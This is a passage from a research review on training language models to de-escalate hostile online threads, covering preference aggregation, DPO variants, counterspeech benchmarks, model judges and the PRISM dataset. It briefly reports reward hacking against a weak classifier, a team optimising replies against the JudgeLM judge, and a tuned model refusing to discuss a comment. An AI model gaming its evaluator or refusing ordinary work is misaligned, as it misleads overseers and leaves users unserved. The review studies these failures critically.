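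Social choice theory does not supply a single correct rule for combining raters' preferences. Arrow's theorem, from the 1950s, shows that with three or more options, only a dictatorship satisfies a short list of reasonable-sounding conditions. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters and three options in which three established rules each pick a different winner. They favor an explicit rule because people can see it and argue about it, whereas most people who use DPO are unaware of the Borda count inside it.

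Developers can already train with an alternative called Nash learning from human feedback. It looks for the model whose replies raters would prefer at least half the time over those of any rival model. In the example with (d), it would choose the rebuttal, and adding exact copies of a reply would not change the result. Halpern and colleagues report that it also has the best possible worst-case guarantee on raters' average satisfaction, given only anonymous comparisons. But without a penalty for moving away from the reference model, it always writes whichever reply beats all the others, however narrowly, so if 65% of raters preferred the question, the other 35% would never get the reply they prefer.

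### How much people care

Comparisons record which answer a rater prefers but not how strongly, so pooling them can hurt a minority with more at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from richer families and slightly prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for poorer students. Training on the pooled ratings makes the chatbot leave out information that the poorer students badly need.

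The same can happen in the town-hall thread. Suppose 90 of 100 raters belong to M and 10 to T, and the choice matters ten times as much to members of T, so each M rater's preference counts for 1 point and each T rater's for 10. In M, 63 people prefer the question and 27 the rebuttal, which gives the question a net 36 points. In T, 8 prefer the rebuttal and 2 the question, which gives the rebuttal a net 60 points. The rebuttal therefore has the higher average satisfaction, although 65 of the 100 raters prefer the question.

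Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, conclude that a single model serves diverse users best if it maximises the average reward across types of user. Doing so requires information about the raters, and Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover average satisfaction from anonymous comparisons. Shirali and colleagues show that, with feedback from every type of user, a DPO-style loss can find the best model given enough data, but that no such loss can use the data efficiently.

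Collecting slightly more data from each rater helps. With only one comparison per person, researchers cannot distinguish an indifferent population from an evenly divided one. Halpern and colleagues report that, under mild conditions, two comparisons per person can reveal the types of rater. The review *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) also recommends collecting richer feedback than binary choices when raters fall into hidden groups.

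A developer who already has an anonymous dataset can at least find out where people disagree. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that output a range of scores for each reply instead of one number. They tested these on data in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, with no labels showing which was which. The text itself explained 89% of the variation in the helpfulness data and 77% in the harmlessness data, but only 53% in the two combined. A wide range for reply (b) would show the developer that raters disagree about it, which the average score alone would not.

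Giving strong feelings more weight risks catering to whoever holds the most extreme preferences, which Siththaranjan and colleagues warn against. In a hostile exchange, the commenter's allies may care as intensely as the people they attack.

### Reweighting the raters

The simplest remedy is to decide how much each group should count. If L_g is the average DPO loss on the ratings from group g, training becomes

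minimise the sum over groups of w_g · L_g

where the weights w_g add up to 1. Equal weights for M and T give the 45% row of the table, whatever the number of raters from each. This corrects for accidents of recruitment, needs almost no change to the software, and leaves a record of the decision that others can inspect. Conitzer and colleagues suggest borrowing methods from citizens' assemblies to recruit raters who represent the people affected, or letting those people elect representatives.

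However, the weights now determine the outcome. Moving M's weight from 59% to 61% switches the favoured reply, and no statistical test can show which is right. A large weight on a small group also magnifies the quirks of its few raters. The model still amplifies the winning preference, so the losing side sees little of what it wanted.

### Protecting the worst-served group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, judge a model by the group it serves worst:

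maximise ( the lowest average reward of any group ) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

In one experiment, researchers had GPT-4 play raters from two groups with different preferences, then trained a single reward model on their choices. When the groups were the same size, the model predicted one group's choices correctly 70% of the time. When that group was outnumbered ten to one, this fell to 42%, which is worse than chance.

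The method groups raters without needing group labels. It starts with several reward models, assigns each rater to the model that best predicts that rater's choices, retrains each model on its assigned raters, and repeats. The language model then trains on whichever group currently has the lowest average reward. Against the untuned model, with GPT-4 as judge, the resulting model won 57.5% of comparisons by the majority's standards and 60% by the minority's. A model trained on the ten-to-one data with a single reward model won 55% and 45%, respectively.

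In a smaller test by the same researchers, the majority wanted positive film reviews and the minority wanted short ones. A review can be both positive and short, so this was a favourable test.

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, apply the same principle to DPO:

minimise the largest L_g of any group

As training proceeds, groups with a high loss gain weight. If M and T share a single model, any shift towards the question raises T's loss, and any shift towards the rebuttal raises M's. The worst-case loss is therefore lowest at a margin of zero, so training leaves the model where it started. A 60–40 weighting gives the same result. More generally, *MPO* (2025) shows that protecting the worst-off group amounts to using a weighted sum with the least favourable weights, which the procedure selects.

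A tie may be fair when each of two replies offends a different group. The method is more useful when the data include a reply that both groups accept, perhaps "The families asked only for a hall on Friday evenings. Which change worries you?" Developers who plan to use the method should collect such replies.

Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that average performance can fall, and they offer a setting that trades off the worst case against the average. They found little benefit when groups were of similar size and equally easy to learn. The loss is also an imperfect way to identify the worst-served group, because a group whose members split 50–50 on every pair can never have a loss below 0.693. Such a group may keep its weight even though no model could serve it better.

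### Conditioning on the community

Ramesh and colleagues also include the group's name in the prompt so that the model can learn a different answer for each group. Training then adjusts π(y | x, g), the probability of reply y in context x for group g, so the groups no longer have to share one set of probabilities. They tested a variant of their method on survey questions with answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, and it improved accuracy for the worst-served country compared with ordinary training.

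For a forum with its own membership and rules, this is probably the most natural remedy, because the people who live with the replies are the ones whose preferences count. But training still amplifies the majority preference within each community. With β at 0.1, the model favours the question by about 4,800 to 1 on a forum for M and the rebuttal by about a million to 1 on a forum for T. The 30% of M who wanted a rebuttal would almost never see one.

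The newspaper's comment section is harder, because both groups read the same thread and the developer must still decide whose label goes into the prompt. A forum whose members enjoy attacking newcomers would get a model that suits them. Halpern and colleagues raise a similar worry that personalisation can reinforce the views people already hold, and they cite calls to limit it.

### Keeping several models

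A developer can also leave the choice open until someone needs a reply. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, train a family of models on separately rated qualities. If r₁ scores gentleness and r₂ scores how well a reply corrects falsehoods, each model in the family solves

maximise average( w₁ · r₁ + w₂ · r₂ ) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

for a different pair of weights. Their modified DPO loss learns from preference pairs about one quality and adjusts the margin for each pair by the difference in the other. It needed about a third of the computation of the equivalent reinforcement learning. A moderator could then pick the gentler or the firmer model for each thread.

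Halpern and colleagues describe another version that doesn't require defining groups. It fits a small set of reward functions that together reproduce the observed split, so functions with about 65% of the total weight would score the question higher. Software can then show a user one draft of each kind. This suits a tool that helps people write their own replies, since the person posting makes the final choice.

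It suits an automatic system less well, because a newspaper's official account will usually post one reply. Conitzer and colleagues add that separate systems can divide people unnecessarily, and that some institutions, such as national governments, may need a single system for everyone.

### Who draws the group boundaries

Apart from that last version, most of these remedies depend on a list of groups or qualities, and the list can matter as much as the ratings. Suppose M and T have equal weights, which gives odds of 7 to 1 for the rebuttal. If the developer then lists the older and younger members of T as separate groups, with the same preferences as before, and weights all three groups equally, support for the question drops from 45% to 37% and the odds for the rebuttal rise to about 236 to 1.

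Even when an algorithm finds the groups, the developer's choices still affect whose preferences count. In MaxMin-RLHF, the developer sets the number of groups in advance, and if that number is too low, a small faction's preferences can be lost within a larger group. Researchers often don't explain such choices. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (Dönmez and Falenska, 2026) reviewed 281 papers on making AI behave in socially desirable ways and found that many did not clearly define whose preferences they meant to serve, and few justified their design choices with any theory.

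The objectives also don't distinguish the targets of an attack from the attackers. Commenters who enjoy baiting the newcomers are a minority with distinctive preferences too, so a rule that protects the worst-served group will also protect them if they are listed as a group. To keep them off the list, the developer has to decide before training starts whose preferences deserve weight.

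## Laboratory tests of trained and prompted models

In most laboratory experiments, researchers decide whose preferences count without discussing the choice. One annotator writes the good replies, or a model judge picks them, and the researchers measure how well a model does by that standard. Much of this work concerns counterspeech, because that field already had collections of hateful posts paired with replies.

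### DPO for counterspeech

In *Northeastern Uni at Multilingual Counterspeech Generation*, Wadhwa, Xu and colleagues (2025) tuned Llama-3, an open model from Meta, for a research competition. Entrants had to generate replies to hateful statements in English, Italian, Spanish and Basque. Each statement came with five background sentences from news articles and Wikipedia, some of them irrelevant. The organisers explain in *The First Workshop on Multilingual Counterspeech Generation at COLING 2025* (Bonaldi, Vallecillo-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2025) that a single graduate-level annotator wrote the English example replies from this material, at about 17 an hour. Translation software and human editors then produced the versions in the other three languages. Each language had 396 examples for training and 100 for the final test.

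In each training pair, Wadhwa and colleagues used the annotator's reply as the chosen one. For the rejected reply, they prompted GPT-4o to support the hateful statement without repeating it. Nobody compared two candidate replies, so the pairs record only that one person's counterspeech is better than machine-written hatred, which few people would dispute.

The team entered three models. Run 1 was the base version of Llama-3 after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and run 2 was the instruction-following version after SFT. Run 3 was the run 1 model with further training by direct preference optimization (DPO). The team also tried DPO on the instruction-following version but left it out because it showed signs of getting worse in validation.

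| Language | Run 1 (SFT, base) | Run 2 (SFT, instruct) | Run 3 (run 1 plus DPO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 965.5 | 990 | 1191 |
| Italian | 830 | 905.5 | 1004 |
| Basque | 1107.5 | 1158 | 1145 |
| Spanish | 894.5 | 845 | 873 |

The scores are tournament points. For each hateful statement, a model judge called JudgeLM compared the replies from two entries and gave a point to the entry with the better reply, or half a point to each for a tie. An entry's points depend on the other entries, so they can't be compared between languages.

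The fairest comparison is between runs 1 and 3, which differ only in the DPO stage. DPO raised the score by 23% in English, 21% in Italian and 3% in Basque, but lowered it by 2% in Spanish. The instruction-following model did better in Basque without DPO. Wadhwa and colleagues write that run 3 outperformed the others on all metrics, but their results contradict this.

It isn't clear how to interpret the uneven results as evidence of transfer between languages, because accounts of the training data conflict. The paper states that all training was in English, but Bonaldi and colleagues list the team as training on all four languages, and the paper mentions a training set of 1,500 lines, close to four times 396. If the model was trained only on English, the gain carried over to Italian but mostly not to Basque or Spanish. If it was trained on all four, DPO did little in two of its training languages.

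Either way, a simple prompt did far better. The winning English entry, with 2,523 points, used a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with no further training, prompted to pick out the relevant background sentences and then write a reply. The annotator's own replies, entered for comparison, earned 1,175.5 points, slightly fewer than run 3. On a measure of similarity to the annotator's replies, run 3 came second among the English entries and the winner came near the bottom. So the training taught the model to write more or less like the annotator, but the judge gave higher scores to the winner's less similar replies.

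### What the tuned model wrote

Wadhwa and colleagues print two of the DPO model's replies. The first responds to a hateful statement that calls all Muslims criminals and demands their removal from Britain. The SFT model answered that violence by a small minority does not make all Muslims guilty. The DPO model replied that "the majority of ISIS are not Muslims".

The background sentences included a statement by American Muslims that ISIS fighters are not "true Muslims", which condemns the group and does not describe its members' religion. The DPO model's reply turned this into a factual claim that is false in any ordinary sense, since the group's members profess Islam, and the commenter can easily attack it. Wadhwa and colleagues nevertheless present the reply as an example of DPO's advantage, because it uses the background material to confront the accusation.

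The second statement ranks Jews below animals. In reply, all three models generated the claim that every religion upholds the equal dignity of human beings. The DPO model then added a question that begins "Are you saying that you are not aware of it" and ends in garbled background text about the futility of defining a supreme being. Wadhwa and colleagues consider the reply firm but polite and suggest that it forces the reader to reconsider, but they did not test it on readers.

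Both replies are much closer to (b), the rebuttal in the town-hall example, than to (a), the sympathetic question. The training pairs probably encouraged this. Every rejected reply endorsed the hatred, so the most obvious difference between the chosen and rejected replies was that the chosen ones opposed it. A model could widen the margin between them by opposing the hateful statement more forcefully, and nothing in the pairs rewarded it for being gentle with the person who made the statement.

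Confronting a hateful claim is different from de-escalation, though it may be the right thing to do, especially for the people the claim targets. People who do it are often far from calm. *Assessing How Hate, Counterspeech, and Toxicity Affect Hate Group Newcomers* (2024) reports that replies classified as counterspeech in hateful Reddit forums were about 88% more toxic than replies that were neither counterspeech nor hate speech. The competition could not have measured de-escalation, because its hateful statements were originally generated by a language model and had no surrounding thread.

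### What JudgeLM measures

JudgeLM is an open model trained on GPT-4's verdicts about other models' answers, so it can differ from human raters in the same ways GPT-4 does. The competition used it because Zubiaga, Soroa and Agerri (2024), in *A LLM-Based Ranking Method for the Evaluation of Automatic Counter-Narrative Generation*, had found that its rankings agreed well with people's. Three annotators compared replies to 20 hateful English messages, each time choosing the one they thought would combat the hate speech more effectively. The replies came from eight model set-ups and a ninth source, the reference replies in two counterspeech collections, which experts had written or reviewed. When the nine sources were ranked by wins, the annotators' ranking and JudgeLM's had a correlation of 0.88.

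That correlation seems to result from a mistake. The annotators ranked the reference replies second, and the published results place them third in JudgeLM's ranking, although five other sources have more points. Ranking strictly by points puts them sixth in JudgeLM's ranking and lowers the correlation to 0.70.

Zubiaga and colleagues observe that JudgeLM scored long, detailed replies higher, while the annotators preferred shorter, more direct ones. JudgeLM also gave higher scores to replies that cited specific research, although it could not verify the facts. It gave generous scores to a Llama-2 chat model that often apologised and declined to answer, perhaps because JudgeLM's training data contained similar refusals.

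In English, DPO made the replies about 40% longer, and JudgeLM tends to reward length. Length can't fully explain the DPO result, because the Spanish replies also grew, by a quarter, and their score fell. But the judge had no way to penalise a false claim like the one about ISIS, and no one had checked whether its scores agreed with people's in Italian, Spanish or Basque. The Basque scores came from a different judge, which the organisers trained for the purpose.

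Entrants could also optimise their replies directly for the judge, JudgeLM, because the organisers had given them the scoring code. One team repeatedly generated replies, scored them with JudgeLM and refined the best. It finished first in Basque and second in Italian. Its replies may have been good, but its score is not independent evidence of that.

The annotators predicted which reply would be more effective against hate speech, but nobody tested those predictions, so even a perfect match with their choices would not measure de-escalation. The annotators also often disagreed with each other. Their average Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.42 on one collection of messages and 0.58 on the other.

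### Training on predicted outcomes

Wadhwa and colleagues describe their work as the first to use alignment methods such as DPO for counterspeech. They may have been the first to use DPO, but two 2024 papers had already used reinforcement learning with feedback from a model: *Intent-conditioned and Non-toxic Counterspeech Generation using Multi-Task Instruction Tuning with RLAIF* and *Outcome-Constrained Large Language Models for Countering Hate Speech*, by Hong, Blanco and colleagues. Hong and colleagues came closer to training for de-escalation, because they rewarded a model for what was likely to happen after its reply.

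The study used two outcomes. The first was low incivility in the rest of the conversation, measured with the weighted score of Yu, Blanco and Hong, and the second was the hateful commenter's return with a comment that was not hateful. The second outcome partly addresses the problem of silent threads, because the model gets less credit when the commenter leaves than when they return without being hateful.

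Since the researchers could not wait for real threads, they trained two classifiers on Reddit conversations to predict these outcomes from a hateful comment and the reply to it. They then tried several ways of steering Llama-2-7B-chat, a small open model:

- Prompting: they asked the model for a reply that would lead to the outcome.
- Selection: they generated up to ten replies and kept the one with the best prediction.
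- SFT: they trained the model on real replies that the outcome had followed.
- Reinforcement learning: they used a classifier's prediction as the reward. A good outcome earned 2 points, a middling one 1 and a bad one 0, minus a KL penalty.

The table shows how often the classifiers predicted the desired outcome for 2,843 test comments. Each method was aimed at the outcome in its column.

| Method | Low incivility | Non-hateful return |
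|---|---|---|
| Plain request for counterspeech | 23% | 18% |
| Prompt asking for the outcome | 54% | 45% |
| Same prompt, best of ten replies | 86% | 86% |
| SFT on replies with the outcome | 18% | 35% |
| Reinforcement learning | 77% | 62% |
| Replies by crowd workers | 27% | 37% |

By these scores, reinforcement learning worked well and SFT on successful replies had almost no effect, but the same classifiers supplied both the rewards and the scores. Choosing the best of ten replies by a classifier's score necessarily raises that score, whether or not the chosen replies would work better on Reddit.

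The classifiers were also weak. On real conversations, the incivility classifier assigned the correct level to 48% of replies, while always answering "medium" would have been right for 49%. Its predictions of low incivility were right about a third of the time. Hong and colleagues defend it by arguing that similar models can identify which of two replies preceded the more civil conversation, with F1 scores between 0.66 and 0.75, which is better than guessing. But reinforcement learning is prone to reward hacking, in which a model learns to exploit the classifier's mistakes, and a weak classifier makes many of them.

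The researchers also asked two graduate assistants to read 50 replies from each of three methods. The assistants judged whether each reply was likely to stop the spread of hate and foster constructive conversation. Their ranking was the reverse of the classifier's:

| Method | Classifier predicts low incivility | Assistants judge effective |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt, best of ten | 86% | 54% |
| Reinforcement learning | 77% | 72% |
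| SFT on expert counterspeech | 23% | 80% |

Format accounts for some of the difference, because many of the prompted replies were essays, letters or scripts for several speakers. The assistants' judgments were also not a firm standard, since they agreed on effectiveness for only 64% of the replies before discussing their differences. One reply from a model tuned with SFT told a commenter that anyone who believed women would never be the main audience for games was "living in a fantasy world". The assistants rated it good, though the commenter might well have taken it as an insult.

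The replies from reinforcement learning had a different fault. The printed examples are calm, impersonal lectures about respect. One apologises and refuses to discuss a comment about a video game because the comment contains a slur. In a further test, the researchers took a model already tuned on crowd workers' counterspeech and trained it for low incivility. Across the whole test set, the resulting model used only words found in the crowd workers' replies, and its ratio of distinct words to total words rounded to zero. It had probably learned to give nearly everyone the same answer, which is the failure the KL penalty is meant to prevent.

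Hong and colleagues decided against posting the replies on social media because they considered it difficult and arguably unethical. They suggest that moderators could use the models to help draft replies. A later paper, *Echoes of Discord* (2025), continues the forecasting half of the project by predicting whether a hateful commenter will leave, return with more hate, or return without it. It does not train a model to write replies, although a more accurate forecast would make a better reward for training one.

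### Imitating civil and uncivil forums

A developer might instead hope to teach a model to be civil by training it on a well-run forum. Churina and Jaidka (2026), in *Incivility and Rigidity*, tested this with GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model. They used SFT to train one version on posts from ChangeMyView, a closely moderated Reddit forum where people invite others to argue them out of an opinion. They trained a second version on Twitter replies to members of the US Congress, and a third on both. For comparison, they gave the untuned model a few example posts in the prompt (few-shot prompting).

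Each model wrote political arguments from lists of keywords, and Perspective scored them. The baselines appear to be the human posts themselves.

| Source of posts | Text scored | Respect | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | Human posts | 0.582 | 0.180 |
| | Few-shot prompting | 0.557 | 0.064 |
| | SFT | 0.520 | 0.210 |
| Twitter and Reddit | Human posts | 0.480 | 0.187 |
| | Few-shot prompting | 0.538 | 0.073 |
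| | SFT | 0.440 | 0.176 |
| Twitter | Human posts | 0.381 | 0.194 |
| | Few-shot prompting | 0.520 | 0.082 |
| | SFT | 0.348 | 0.180 |

Few-shot prompting gave more respectful and much less toxic text than SFT in all three cases. The tuned models' text stayed close to that of the people whose writing they were trained on. That writing was often uncivil even on Reddit, the more civil forum, where human annotators had found uncivil language in 29.5% of the posts that engaged with other users, compared with 43.9% on Twitter.

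The paper's abstract calls the Reddit-tuned model safer, but that model has the highest toxicity score. The gap is small. The text reports that tuning on Reddit raised toxicity by 0.8 standard deviations, which would be a large effect, but the printed averages and spreads imply only about 0.2. The large effect in these results is the drop in toxicity from prompting.

The prompted model's calmer text expressed almost no disagreement, a drawback that the toxicity scores don't measure. Churina and Jaidka also had a language model rate how strongly each argument disagreed with another view, on a scale from 0 to 12, and human annotators confirmed its ratings. The tuned models averaged between 7.7 and 8.2, about the same as the human posts. The untuned model scored between 0.9 and 1.8 with the prompts they report. A system like that would write reply (a) every time, so someone hoping for reply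 (b) would find it useless.

The prompted arguments also look formulaic. Their curiosity scores were all close to 0.93, while those of the human posts varied widely. When the researchers asked the model to be polite, one output invited everyone to "start a conversation and share ideas" and then added hashtags calling a politician a crook and urging voters to remove her.

The arguments were written from keywords, so the experiment can't show how a hostile commenter would respond to them. It does show that the choice of training data matters less than a developer might expect when the alternative is a chat model that is already polite. Zubiaga and colleagues likewise found that training on human counterspeech improved a raw Mistral model but made the chat and instruction-following models worse.

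### Mediating flame wars

Li, Alnaibari and colleagues (2025) tested models on whole quarrels in *From Moderation to Mediation*, whereas the studies described so far used single messages. They collected 1,834 Reddit posts from forums about games, lifestyle, religion, social justice, sport and technology, then used Google's Gemini 2.5 to estimate how likely each was to contain a flame war, a long exchange of personal attacks. They kept 737 threads and used Gemini to identify the two users who fought most in each.

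Twelve models, none trained for mediation, then acted as mediators. They ranged from small open models to GPT-5.1 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, which were among the strongest available at the time. Each model had two tasks: assessing the quarrel by pointing out unfair claims and moments of escalation ("judgment"), and writing a message meant to calm the participants ("steering").

Three large models proposed principles for what a good mediator should do in each thread, and a fourth merged their lists. Three human annotators then kept, edited or deleted each principle. This gives people some say in what counts as constructive, though they mostly revised standards that models had written. A model judge then scored each mediation against the principles on a scale from 1 to 10.

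The average scores ran from 7.81 for Llama-3.2-3B to 8.41 for two Claude models. Li and colleagues conclude that commercial models clearly outperform open ones. The commercial models did score higher on average, but the whole range is only 0.6 points, and GPT-5 tied with Qwen3-4B, an open model small enough to run on an ordinary computer. The tie seems more likely to arise because the judge, Llama-3-8B, gives around 8 to anything fluent and considerate than because the two models mediate equally well. No human mediation was scored the same way, so there is no human baseline for comparison.

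Li and colleagues compared the models' messages with human-written ones from an earlier dataset. The models wrote much longer messages that were harder to read. Human mediators asked more questions and addressed people as "you" more often. The comparison covers only style and doesn't show which messages worked better.

The closest thing to a test of de-escalation was a simulation. The researchers inserted a mediator's message into a thread and had another model write the users' next comments. They counted negative words, exclamation marks and capital letters, and scored how argumentative the comments were. The toxicity measure was 25.4 with Qwen3-4B as mediator and 39.9 with Qwen2.5-7B. Argumentativeness barely differed between mediators.

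Li and colleagues say that mediation reduced toxicity, but they report no figure for the same threads without mediation. Readers can therefore compare the mediators but can't tell whether any of them helped. The simulation results also leave out the six commercial models.

The paper identifies the model that played the users as Qwen3-4B in its description of the method but as Llama-3-8B in its experimental settings. Qwen3-4B was also the mediator with the lowest toxicity, so if it played the users, the study's best result came from a model calming a copy of itself. If Llama-3-8B played the users, it also judged the mediators.

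### What simulated calm can show

The model chosen to play the users can affect the results more than the reply being tested. *Reducing Conversational Escalation in Large Language Model Dialogue with Nonviolent Communication Constraints* (Sun, Xu and Li, 2026) tested a prompt based on Nonviolent Communication, a method that encourages people to acknowledge feelings and avoid blame. Three assistant models each talked with three simulated users who were upset about a conflict at home, at work or in their community. A model judge scored the change in the user's mood from −2 (sharp escalation) to +2 (marked calming).

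| Model playing the user | Standard prompt | Nonviolent prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | +1.02 | +1.11 |
| Qwen3-4B | +0.50 | +0.66 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.53 | −0.35 |

The assistant in the table is always Llama-3.1-8B. The special prompt improved its score by 0.08 to 0.18, while changing the simulated user changed the score by about 1.5. A developer who tested only with the first user would conclude that the assistant calms people, and one who tested only with the third would conclude that it makes them angrier.

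The direction of the prompt's effect was more stable, as the prompt improved the score in all nine combinations of assistant and user. Simulation may therefore be more useful for comparing two replies than for predicting how a conversation will go, provided the comparison holds for several simulated users. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that simulated users may not capture the variety of real ones.

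Simulated users also behave in ways that make them easier to calm. The instructions in this study told them they could calm down, stay tense or "escalate slightly" depending on the assistant, which ruled out a furious reaction. Chat models also tend to avoid abuse. *Forecasting Conversation Derailments Through Generation* (2025) found that ordinary models were unlikely to write offensive comments and had to be fine-tuned on real conversations to produce believable ones. If a simulated troll turns polite after a mediator's message, the message may have worked, or the model may have returned to its usual manner.

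A careful prompt can counteract this. Tsirmpas, Androutsopoulos and Pavlopoulos (2025), in *Designing Synthetic Discussion Generation Systems*, got safety-trained models to behave toxically throughout a discussion by giving them suitable roles and context, but could not easily get them to stay quiet. Their simulated participants rarely passed up a turn, whereas real Reddit threads often go silent after a reply to a hateful post. Such simulations therefore omit one of the most common outcomes of a reply, as well as the silent readers, some of whom may belong to the group under attack.

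Tsirmpas and colleagues recommend simulations as pilot studies, which they estimate cost 1,600 times less than experiments with people. In their own pilot, models acting as facilitators intervened constantly, even when the discussion didn't need it. Earlier research on online communities had linked such behaviour to frustration and toxicity among real participants, and a developer can fix it before involving anyone. Success in a simulation is weaker evidence than a fault like this one, because real participants may be less cooperative than the simulated ones.

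### Other trained systems

Recent papers apply preference tuning and reinforcement learning to related tasks. *Align Generative Artificial Intelligence with Human Preferences* (2026) uses a DPO-based method to write businesses' responses to online reviews from dissatisfied customers. *Teaching LLMs Human-Like Editing of Inappropriate Argumentation via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains models to edit an inappropriate argument rather than reply to it.

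*ProMediConv* (2026) comes closer to de-escalation by training a mediator for legal disputes. The mediator learns through reinforcement learning which strategy to use at each point in a conversation of up to 20 turns. Language models play the disputing parties and decide who speaks next. Another model answers the same multiple-choice question about the mediation's progress several times, and the average of its answers is the reward. This method trains on later turns, which DPO on single replies cannot do. But because the parties are all models, the mediator may learn strategies that work only on models.

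A DPO experiment in *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) shows that a model can do well on training measures and still not behave as intended. The researchers wanted a model to endorse users' actions about as often as people do, instead of siding with them too readily. As a baseline for their own method, they trained Qwen3-8B on preference pairs built from human answers. The loss and related measures indicated that training was working as specified, but the model still missed the target on open-ended questions, where the right amount of endorsement was more than zero. A model for hostile exchanges needs a similar balance, since it has to acknowledge a commenter's feelings without endorsing the attack.

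Work on counterspeech has also continued, mostly with SFT or elaborate prompting. *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* (2026) tunes Llama-2-13B on existing counterspeech and adds information about the person it is answering. *Counter with Evidence!* (2026) describes a system of several cooperating models. Thirty expert annotators compared its replies with those of other systems and found its arguments more effective than those of a Llama model tuned with SFT in 93% of comparisons. The annotators were judging the strength of the arguments, however, and a strong argument may be especially unwelcome to an angry commenter.

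No published experiment appears to have tested replies from a model tuned with DPO or reinforcement learning in live hostile threads. Live trials have used other kinds of replies. *Reducing the rate of personal insults in social media with bystander bots* (2026) describes a bot that posted messages on Reddit drawn from a set of 35 written by people, and *Taming Toxic Talk* (2026) reports on GPT-4 chatbots that talked with people who had posted toxic comments.

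## What existing preference datasets reward, and who rated them

Ratings are expensive to collect, so a developer who wants a model to calm quarrels may well start with someone else's published preference data. The model then learns the preferences of people the developer didn't choose. The best-documented collection of this kind is PRISM, which Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues built in November and December 2023 and describe in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. They paid 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, to answer a survey about themselves and about how AI should behave. Of these, 1,396 then held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models.

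Participants wrote the opening message of each conversation. Up to four models answered, and the participant scored each answer on a 100-point slider. The conversation then continued with the highest-scoring model. The researchers asked participants to spend a third of their conversations on something controversial in their community and another third on their values, so immigration, abortion and religion came up often. The researchers gave participants no guidelines on what makes a good answer.

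The models in PRISM included GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, which are now several generations old. The researchers told them to keep answers under 50 words, but the answers averaged 89. A developer who uses PRISM today is therefore training on choices between short answers from models much weaker than current ones.

### Who the raters were

| Trait | Share of the 1,500 participants |
|---|---|
| Region of birth | United States 22.5%, rest of Europe 20.9%, United Kingdom 19.5%, Latin America and the Caribbean 9.7%, Australia and New Zealand 8.6%, Africa 7.9%, Asia 4.0%, Canada 3.3%, Middle East 3.3% |
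| Ethnicity | White 64.6%, Black 8.1%, Hispanic 8.1%, Asian 6.3%, mixed 4.5%, Middle Eastern or Arab 0.9% |
| Religion | None 50.8%, Christian 32.5%, agnostic 4.7%, Jewish 2.8%, Muslim 2.1%, Hindu 0.3%, Sikh 0.2% |
| Age | Under 35 50.1%, 35 to 54 29.7%, 55 and over 20.2% |
| Gender | Men 50.5%, women 47.9%, non-binary 1.4% |
| Education | University degree 58.5% |
| English | Native speaker 59.1%, fluent 27.0% |

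The group was less varied than the count of 75 countries suggests. Of the 118 participants born in Africa, 91 were born in South Africa, and of the 50 born in the Middle East, 47 were born in Israel. Nine participants were born in India and four in China. The researchers recruited only fluent English speakers, all through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. About 99% of the text is in English. People who quarrel online in Hindi, Arabic or Mandarin are almost entirely missing, as are people who don't do paid online tasks.

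In the town-hall example, the preferences of the targeted minority congregation matter a great deal. PRISM has 31 Muslim raters but only three Sikh raters. A developer can't estimate a group's preferences from three people, and the remedies that reweight or protect groups of raters need such an estimate.

Earlier datasets drew on even narrower groups of raters. In an influential Anthropic dataset, 28 workers supplied more than 80% of the feedback, and according to Kirk and colleagues, all of them lived in the United States.

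### Which answers they preferred

Kyrychenko and colleagues used the Perspective scores to find out what kind of answer PRISM participants liked. They scored the models' answers in 7,960 English conversations, merging reasoning and nuance into one measure because the two scores were nearly interchangeable. One statistical model predicted whether a participant would rate an answer highest among those shown, and another predicted the rating itself, on a logarithmic scale.

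| Attribute of the answer | Top-rated, all | Top-rated, controversial | Score, all | Score, controversial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and nuance | 1.036* | 1.453* | 1.217* | 1.571* |
| Curiosity | 0.324* | 0.129 | −0.159* | −0.287* |
| Compassion | −0.097 | 0.014 | 0.176* | 0.116 |
| Respect | −0.095 | −0.364 | −0.057 | −0.363* |
| Affinity | 0.129 | 0.364 | −0.023 | 0.326* |
| Personal story | −0.441* | −0.705* | −0.650* | −0.826* |
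| Toxicity | 0.729* | 0.914* | −0.659* | −0.655* |

Each number is the change in the log-odds of being top-rated, or in the log of the score, when the attribute rises from 0 to 1 and the other attributes stay fixed. An asterisk marks results that passed the researchers' threshold for very strong evidence.

The paper also expresses these effects as percentages, but it converts them incorrectly. A rise in reasoning from 0 to 1 increases the odds by 182%, and the paper divides this by ten to get 18.2% for a rise of 0.1. But the effects compound, so a rise of 0.1 multiplies the odds by exp(0.1036), an increase of 10.9%. For toxicity, the correct figure is 7.6%, not 10.7%. The error overstates positive effects and understates negative ones. For example, a rise of 0.1 in personal storytelling reduces the odds by 4.3%, not 3.6%. The error doesn't change the direction of any result.

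Reasoning and nuance had the largest effect on both measures, and the effect was even larger in controversial conversations. Compassion raised scores a little but did not make an answer more likely to win. If these preferences carried over to the town-hall thread, raters would probably favour (b), the rebuttal that includes a fact, over (a), the sympathetic question.

### How a toxic answer can win and still score badly

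Toxicity made an answer more likely to be top-rated but lowered its expected score. This can happen if toxic answers divide people. Suppose ten people each see one abrasive answer and three bland ones, and all score the bland ones at around 60. Four people give the abrasive answer 90, and the other six give it 10. Its average is 42, far below the others, yet it comes top for four people, while each bland answer comes top for only two. The logarithm widens the gap between the two measures, since a fall from 60 to 10 counts more than four times as much as a rise from 60 to 90.

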